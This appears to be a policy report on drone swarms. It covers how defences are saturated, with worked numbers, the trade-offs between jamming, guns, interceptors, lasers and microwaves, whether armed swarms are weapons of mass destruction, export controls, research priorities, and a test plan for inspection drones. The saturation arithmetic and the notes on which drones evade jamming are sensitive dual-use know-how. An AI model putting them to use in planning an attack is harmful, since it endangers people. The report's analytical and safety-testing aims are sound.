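A defence is saturated when more drones arrive than it can engage in the time available. If defenders detect drones three kilometres away, approaching at 100 kilometres an hour, they have 108 seconds before the drones arrive. If each engagement takes 4.5 seconds, they can make 24. At 80% success, these stop about 19 drones, so if 50 arrive together, about 31 get through.

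The same 50 drones are much less dangerous if they arrive in separate waves. The figures in the table below are for defenders who can see when they have missed and fire again, and who have time to reload between waves.

| Attack | Drones that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 drones together | 81 |
| 50 drones together | 31 |
| Two waves of 25 | 12 |
| Three waves of 16 or 17 | Fewer than 1 |

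Once the defenders have used all 24 engagements, every additional drone gets through, which is why it matters that the drones arrive together. Well-timed launches can achieve this over a short distance, but Russia's long-range drones tend to arrive minutes apart because they don't adjust their speed to one another. Even a large attack can achieve little without surprise. In April 2024, Iran launched 170 drones at Israel, but they took hours to arrive, and the Israeli military said that none entered Israeli territory.

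Detecting drones earlier can help as much as buying more weapons. If the defenders in the example first detect the drones one kilometre away, they have 36 seconds, enough for only eight engagements.

The calculation is too simple. It treats each shot as independent, although fog or a confused crew could spoil many shots at once, and two guns may waste time on the same drone. Defenders will also use up shots on decoys. On the other hand, some drones that get through will miss, and some weapons can stop many drones at once. The number that get through is also a poor measure of damage, because one drone that hits a fuel depot can do more damage than thirty that land in a field.

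### How the defences compare

The 2018 drone attack in Syria was an early test of two kinds of defence. Russia's defence ministry said its forces stopped all 13 drones, six with electronic warfare and seven with air-defence systems that combine guns and missiles. Defenders now have more options, but each has drawbacks.

| Defence | Works if the drone uses no radio link? | Drones stopped at once | Approximate cost per use, excluding equipment | Main risk to bystanders |
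|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | No | Many | Very little | Lost radio service; drones may fall |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite signals | Only if the drone relies on satellites | Many | Very little | False positions for aircraft and ships |
| Guns | Yes | One per gun | Tens to thousands of dollars | Falling bullets, shells and wreckage |
| Interceptor drones | Yes | One per interceptor | A few thousand dollars | Falling wreckage |
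| Lasers | Yes | One per laser | About £10 | Eye injuries; danger to aircraft |
| High-power microwaves | Yes | Many | About 10 pence | Falling drones; damaged electronics |

The figures for lasers and microwaves come from Britain's defence ministry. They cover only the cost of a shot and exclude the equipment. *The Rising Threat* puts most counter-drone systems at more than $100,000 each.

One jamming transmitter can stop many piloted drones. But jamming doesn't work on a drone that follows a stored route or picks out its target by camera, because there is no control link to cut. Sensors that detect radio signals may also miss such a drone, so defenders need radar, cameras or microphones. A true swarm that communicates by radio would be easier to detect than drones that send no radio signals. Jamming could also disrupt the swarm's coordination, but the drones might still keep flying towards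 their targets.

Losing one layer of defence can overload the next. Suppose jamming stops 30 of 50 piloted drones before they reach the guns from the earlier example. The guns then face 20 drones, and about one gets through on average. If none of the 50 drones uses a radio link or satellite positioning, jamming has no effect and 31 get through.

Interceptor drones have the strongest record in war among the newer options. Ukraine regularly uses them to bring down Shaheds, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A $3,000 interceptor costs more than a $500 quadcopter, but it is still worth using against one if it saves an aircraft worth millions. Finding enough pilots is a harder problem than price. If each interceptor needs its own pilot, stopping 50 drones in two minutes takes dozens of pilots ready to launch. Software that lets one person direct several interceptors, and keeps two from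 chasing the same drone, may therefore be more useful to defenders than to attackers.

A laser has to stay on each drone long enough to burn through a critical part. At five seconds per drone, it could engage about 21 drones in 108 seconds, so it is just as easy to saturate as a gun, although it is cheaper to fire. Rain, fog and smoke also weaken the beam.

High-power microwaves could make mass drone attacks easier to stop, because one pulse can damage the electronics of every drone in the beam. In August 2025 the American company Epirus brought down 49 quadcopters with a single pulse at a demonstration in Indiana. Britain's defence ministry reported in April 2025 that its radio-wave weapon had stopped more than 100 drones over a series of trials. These results are impressive, but the defenders chose the test conditions. The British weapon reaches about a kilometre, which a drone flying at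 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. Shielded electronics and drones arriving from several directions would also make defence harder.

No weapon that brings drones down is entirely safe above a crowd. A single unarmed drone injured a child at the Orlando light show, and a microwave pulse over a stadium could drop dozens, some of them carrying explosives. Kallenborn and Sullivan point out that police face a dilemma because they endanger people both by shooting and by failing to stop an attack. Roofs, nets and hardened shelters avoid part of this problem. They work whether or not a drone uses radio and require no decision in the final seconds, but they cannot cover every public square.

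Most defenders will need several of these methods. Colonel Michael Parent, who helped run an American military trial with 50 or more simulated threats at different speeds and angles, concluded afterwards that defenders need a layered system. A civilian exercise in North Dakota in October 2025 was a three-hour discussion of a hypothetical attack, so it tested the responders' plans more than their weapons. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* reports that a coordinated attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders, and that there were gaps in their legal powers as well as their equipment.

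The threat can also change faster than a government can buy a national system. Colombia announced a $1.8 billion "anti-drone shield" early in 2026, but nothing came of it before the president left office. His successor's government says the project was neither technically nor financially viable.

### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The drones in such a swarm move, choose targets and collaborate without human control, and he says these swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. Each rifle needs a soldier to fire it, but a few people could launch a thousand autonomous drones. Drones whose software can't reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers could kill both.

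Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction (WMD) could have legal consequences. In his original study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn writes that existing WMD treaties would apply, that use of a swarm might justify military intervention, and that governments should negotiate new treaties against proliferation. One existing treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, bans WMD in orbit.

Whether swarms count as weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined these as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Kallenborn himself thinks swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons. But the definition also covers chemical weapons, which can kill far fewer people. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 initially killed 13. American criminal law uses a much broader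 definition that includes ordinary bombs and grenades, so one quadcopter carrying a grenade would qualify.

The objection that swarms would make poor strategic weapons doesn't defeat Kallenborn's argument, because a weapon can kill large numbers of people without deterring a nuclear power. Kallenborn agrees that swarms would be a weak deterrent. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction* reports his reason, which is that an opponent can defend against them more easily than against nuclear weapons.

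Group size is a more serious difficulty. Three armed drones that found and divided up targets by themselves would fit Kallenborn's description, but could not cause mass destruction. Setting a minimum number of drones would exclude them, but an army could keep each group just below the minimum and combine the groups later. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban, because a software update could make human-controlled drones autonomous overnight, whereas a chemical weapon contains a banned substance that inspectors can look for.

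The term is also politically charged because, as Kallenborn acknowledges in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, many people cannot separate it from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If governments applied it to every small autonomous swarm, it might carry less weight when they need it most. The case for using it is stronger for swarms of hundreds or thousands that attack people without human approval. No one is known to have used such a weapon, so a ban would take effect before armies depended on it.

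### Restrictions on sales and exports

Existing export controls do not cover most of the drones that armed groups use. The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, apply to aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A quadcopter from an online shop has a far smaller payload and range.

Kallenborn and Sullivan suggest that manufacturers check customers' identities, use geofencing and monitor vehicles, and that security officials share information with manufacturers. They expect these measures to reduce the threat but not eliminate it. A company that notices an unusual order may give police a useful warning, but attackers can send a buyer with a clean record or buy second-hand. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in 2022, yet both armies kept obtaining its drones through other sellers.

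Import restrictions can also lead armed groups to make their own drones. In November 2026 Colombian police seized three 3D printers that they said an armed group had used to make drone frames, propellers and parts for explosives. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the Associated Press that groups had started making drones as legal imports became more difficult. Printers don't make motors, batteries or computer chips, so controls on those parts might still slow production. But the same parts go into toys, electric bicycles and farm machines.

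Civilian users would bear much of the burden of such restrictions. A licence that takes two months to obtain could make a farmer miss the spraying season. A ban on software for flying several drones would affect inspection companies and light shows before it affected a group that had already copied the code. Limits on camera-based navigation would make civilian drones less safe when they lost satellite signals. Researchers, who already struggle to find affordable robots, would have to pay more or rely on simulation.

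Checks on bulk orders and on the largest commercial models would burden fewer people than licensing every small drone. They would do little against a cartel that needs one quadcopter at a time, but could make it harder to assemble enough drones to saturate defences. Restricting explosives is also practical, because most countries already control them and very few drone owners need them.

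## Which research should come first

Proposals for future swarm research tend to reflect the obstacles their authors meet at work. Roboticists mostly ask for better robots and design methods, while people who study armies ask for test ranges and clearer lines of command.

### What the published agendas ask for

Dorigo and colleagues give most weight to design methods that let an engineer program the robots without knowing how many there will be, and that guarantee performance good enough for commercial safety checks. With current methods, engineers mostly report how well a swarm did in past trials. The team also asks for a shared simulator, a few general-purpose robots, and benchmarks that get harder over time, like those of the RoboCup robot competition. They include security and reliability as well, and explainability because people are unlikely to trust a swarm whose actions nobody can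 explain.

Kegeleirs and Birattari think today's laboratory robots are holding the field back. They would replace these with modern robots that run standard software, and make it normal to test a result on more than one platform. Where capable robots cost too much, researchers could run large tests on a smaller robot, provided they had shown that the software transfers between the two.

The two agendas differ over central control. Dorigo and colleagues see promise in swarms that switch between self-organisation and a temporary hierarchy, but warn that a hierarchy can create a single point of failure. Kegeleirs and Birattari would accept a leader or a central computer wherever useful. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of group the same task and cutting the leader's link halfway through.

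Security gets less attention. Kegeleirs and Birattari call field-tested security an open challenge, but none of the four main changes they recommend concerns it. In the swarm chapter of *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024), Andreagiovanni Reina and Vito Trianni do list security, adaptability and cost among the main obstacles to large demonstrations. Zakir and colleagues say researchers have largely treated security as an afterthought. They call for research on "open" swarms, in which robots from different owners join and leave during a task, so nobody can fix the list of trusted members in advance.

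Arms-control researchers start with how operators control a swarm. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) urged the European Union to make human control a central part of its defence research. Her suggestions include better interfaces, realistic test sites, and software that simulates the effect of a command before the operator sends it. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that tests should include possible enemy actions and that legal review should begin as early as possible, even at the study stage.

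Disaster researchers have a similar concern. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), the main ethical question is whether operators can understand what is happening and respond meaningfully. This requires more than formal control, which one person directing 174 vehicles, as in the OFFSET programme, can have without understanding what is happening.

Researchers should study human control and security together. Dorigo and colleagues suggest that a person could steer a whole swarm through a few robots, because a committed minority can sway a group. They acknowledge that a few malicious robots could take over the swarm in the same way. Anyone who designs this kind of control also has to test what happens when an attacker captures the robots that the others follow.

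Steckler wants the Pentagon to hire people to attack its autonomous systems as an enemy would, for example by poisoning training data or fooling sensors. He also asks for more simulated and live test ranges, minimum standards for maturity and compatibility, and clear human accountability for the use of force. A government could do much of this without waiting for a scientific advance. But the Pentagon's 2025 decision to cut its testing office's staff also cut the office's budget by 80%.

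Some of these demands reappear in the draft rules on autonomous weapons that governments have discussed in Geneva. According to the ICRC (2026), the August draft would require such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which is close to what Dorigo and colleagues want for civilian swarms. Human Rights Watch (2026) highlights limits on the scale, duration, area and number of attacks. Inspectors can easily check a time limit, but they have no agreed measure of how predictable a swarm is. The standard metrics that Kegeleirs and Birattari request would therefore help diplomats as well as engineers.

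Research should arguably start with a shared benchmark on affordable robots, provided it tests more than how fast a swarm finishes a task. The organisers could disable two robots, secretly make a third report false information, and have someone who didn't build the system operate it. Researchers could then compare design methods, defences and interfaces under the same conditions. Teams would soon tune their robots to known attacks, so the organisers would have to keep changing the attacks.

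### Security first, or limited use first?

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, want engineers to answer ten questions satisfactorily before a swarm is deployed. Four cover ethics, law, accountability and the user's ability to intervene. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, each for the single robot and for the whole swarm. Their example is a group of 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. An attacker might hack one robot, or might fool the whole group with fake pollutants without hacking any.

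There are good reasons to solve such problems before deployment. Verbruggen points out that research projects tie up money, time and reputations, so a problem raised at the end is unlikely to change their course. Robot makers face the same difficulty, as Unitree did with the shared keys built into its robots. Operators also learn little about attackers from peaceful use. A thousand flights without an incident are good evidence that the batteries work and the drones can handle wind, but very weak evidence that nobody is waiting to attack a larger fleet. If an attacker then exploits a shared flaw, there may be no small early failure to learn from, and the people below will have been exposed to a risk they never agreed to take.

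People who favour learning through limited use can reply that nobody can list all the problems in advance. Before the test of about a hundred Perdix drones, officials asked for a flight plan for each one, although the drones would choose their own paths in flight. UNIDIR reports that the planners had to learn to assign a box of airspace instead. A flocking simulation would not have revealed that problem. Use can also improve security, because outsiders can take apart a robot that is on sale but rarely get to attack a swarm kept in a laboratory.

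Delaying deployment can also cause deaths. Steckler recalls that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan waited years for mine-resistant vehicles they had urgently requested, and that hundreds died because of the delays. But he also cites the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam, where it often failed when marines used it. These examples don't establish whether speed or caution is better.

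His own compromise is to let soldiers test cheap, simple systems in the field and to examine complex ones thoroughly beforehand. For swarms, that choice is better based on how far a failure could spread and whether anyone could stop it than on price. Ten $500 drones are cheap, but as a group they can fail in ways that none of them would alone.

Some security work has to be done before a company serves its first customer. A shared password, a server that doesn't check who owns a robot, or the lack of an independent way to stop the robots can turn one mistake into the loss of a fleet, and engineers already know how to prevent all three. Other things, such as how much work ten drones give a tired operator, are hard to learn without flying, but a company can test them over empty ground. Hunt and Hauert allow for this approach, suggesting that harbour robots might first look for pollutants that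 aren't critical to safety and that a person can easily check.

### Research that helps rescuers and armies

Almost the same software may let a drone search a collapsed mine or fly an attack through jamming, because both require navigating without satellites. UNIDIR describes a swarm that European universities built to search buildings for dummies representing disaster victims, and a US Army research programme whose swarms are meant for hostage rescue, disasters and contested ground. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) lists a mostly civilian underwater project in which defence companies took part and wrote about military communications and avoiding detection by adversaries. Kegeleirs and Birattari consider tracking individual people across large spaces a particularly promising use for swarms, but the capability that could help a hospital robot find a doctor could also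 help police follow a protester.

Security research is dual-use as well. Defences against hijacking protect a rescue team's swarm from vandals, but they also make an attacker's swarm harder to stop.

The European Union offers the clearest example of a funder's policy. By 2019 it had made lethal autonomous weapons ineligible for its defence research money. Applicants to one of its programmes also had to assess the ethical, legal and social aspects of their projects, and independent experts checked the proposals against standards including humanitarian law and arms-control treaties.

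Verbruggen thought these safeguards left large gaps. Research on unarmed swarms can help someone build armed ones, and the intelligence an unarmed swarm gathers can lead to deadly attacks. Ocean2020, a €35 million naval project, published a page on ethical issues that covered privacy and human rights during the research, but not how armed forces might use the results. The official self-assessment guide didn't mention the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons. One consortium proposed to simulate a swarm that would suppress enemy air defences, and the following year UNIDIR described such a project as EU-funded. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily exclude such work, because the developers can promise that a person will make the decision to fire.

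Refusing all military money could push the work to companies that publish less, and leave fewer outsiders examining the swarms that armies buy. Funders would probably achieve more by paying for tests of misuse and human control in every large swarm project, whoever the intended customer is.

Restricting publication or software licences looks less promising for basic coordination methods. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that cheap sensors, open-source software and ordinary commercial drones have already drastically lowered the barrier for armed groups. A licence that forbids military use might restrain a company but is unlikely to restrain a cartel. Keeping navigation methods secret would deprive fire services of them and be much less likely to stop a well-funded army.

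The case for restraint is stronger for working attacks on robots that people already own. Researchers can first give the maker time to respond, as Olivier Laflamme did with Unitree. This works only if a manufacturer can issue a fix. If the weakness lies in a flocking rule that many teams have copied, there is no single party to warn, and publishing may be the only way to reach them all.

### A staged test for ten inspection drones

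Suppose a utility divides the face of a dam into 400 sections and wants ten drones to photograph them. The drones split the sections among themselves, and one operator supervises the drones. The test below and its thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What to measure | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: 3,000 missions with gusts, lost messages and failed drones, repeated in a second simulator | Collisions, boundary breaches, sections missed | Any collision or breach; coverage more than 10% lower in the second simulator |
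| Closed site: 60 flights with injected faults and dishonest members | Time to obey a stop order, honest drones expelled, sections falsely reported as done | Any drone still flying its mission five seconds after a stop order; a false report that makes another drone crash; results much worse than in simulation |
| Supervised use: 30 inspections of the dam, with the usual human inspection alongside | Cracks missed, operator interventions, unexplained manoeuvres | A serious crack that only the human inspectors found; a manoeuvre that the flight logs can't explain |

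After a failure, the engineers would fix the cause and restart that stage's count. If 3,000 simulated missions produced no failures, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.1%. Sixty flights without a failure at the closed site would show only that the real rate is below about 5%. These flights therefore can't prove that accidents are rare, but they can expose errors in the simulation. The cloakroom robots would have failed at this stage, because they spent far longer near the fire exit than the detailed simulation had predicted.

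A separate team would choose the faults and keep them secret from the designers. It might shift one drone's reported position by ten metres, cut off satellite positioning for all ten at once, or invent extra teammates. Zakir and colleagues counted both the dishonest robots their swarm removed and the honest ones it removed by mistake, and this experiment could use the same measures.

A single drone might also falsely report that it photographed sections it skipped. Suppose each section has a 10% chance of being checked again by a different drone. A drone that skips 40 sections then escapes detection only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰), but one that skips five escapes 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For a 95% chance of catching a drone that skips five, the swarm would have to revisit about 45% of the dam. Ten drones would then do the work of about seven, and the utility would have to decide whether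 the swarm was still worth buying.

Operators could begin supervised use with three drones and add more as the results allowed. They would test the swarm in simulation again after a major software update or the introduction of a new drone model.

*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) sets out the nearest published framework. It also runs from simulation to trials with real robots and their operators, then to verification and a review of ethical risks. Once in service, the swarm is on probation under a governance board that can see its operating data and order changes. The board decides when unexpected behaviour has become rare enough to relax its oversight, and probation resumes after a serious accident.

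The framework is better than the dam example at involving the public, because people affected by the swarm can reject the idea before anyone designs it. It is weaker on hard limits, because it leaves the thresholds to the designers and the board. Its trial stages also don't specifically call for robots that send false information. Winfield and colleagues suggest that robustness "comes for free" in a swarm. Dorigo and colleagues disagree, and a team that assumed robustness might not test the swarm with injected faults.

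The framework's risk assessments draw on an existing standard, BS 8611:2023, which lists 20 ethical hazards of robots and ways for designers to reduce them, but is guidance rather than a code of practice. Hunt and Hauert suggest that a stricter approval process could take inspiration from the one for medicines, in which a regulator can refuse a product. Unlike the formula of an approved pill, however, a swarm's software may change every month, so the regulator would also have to decide which updates require new trials.
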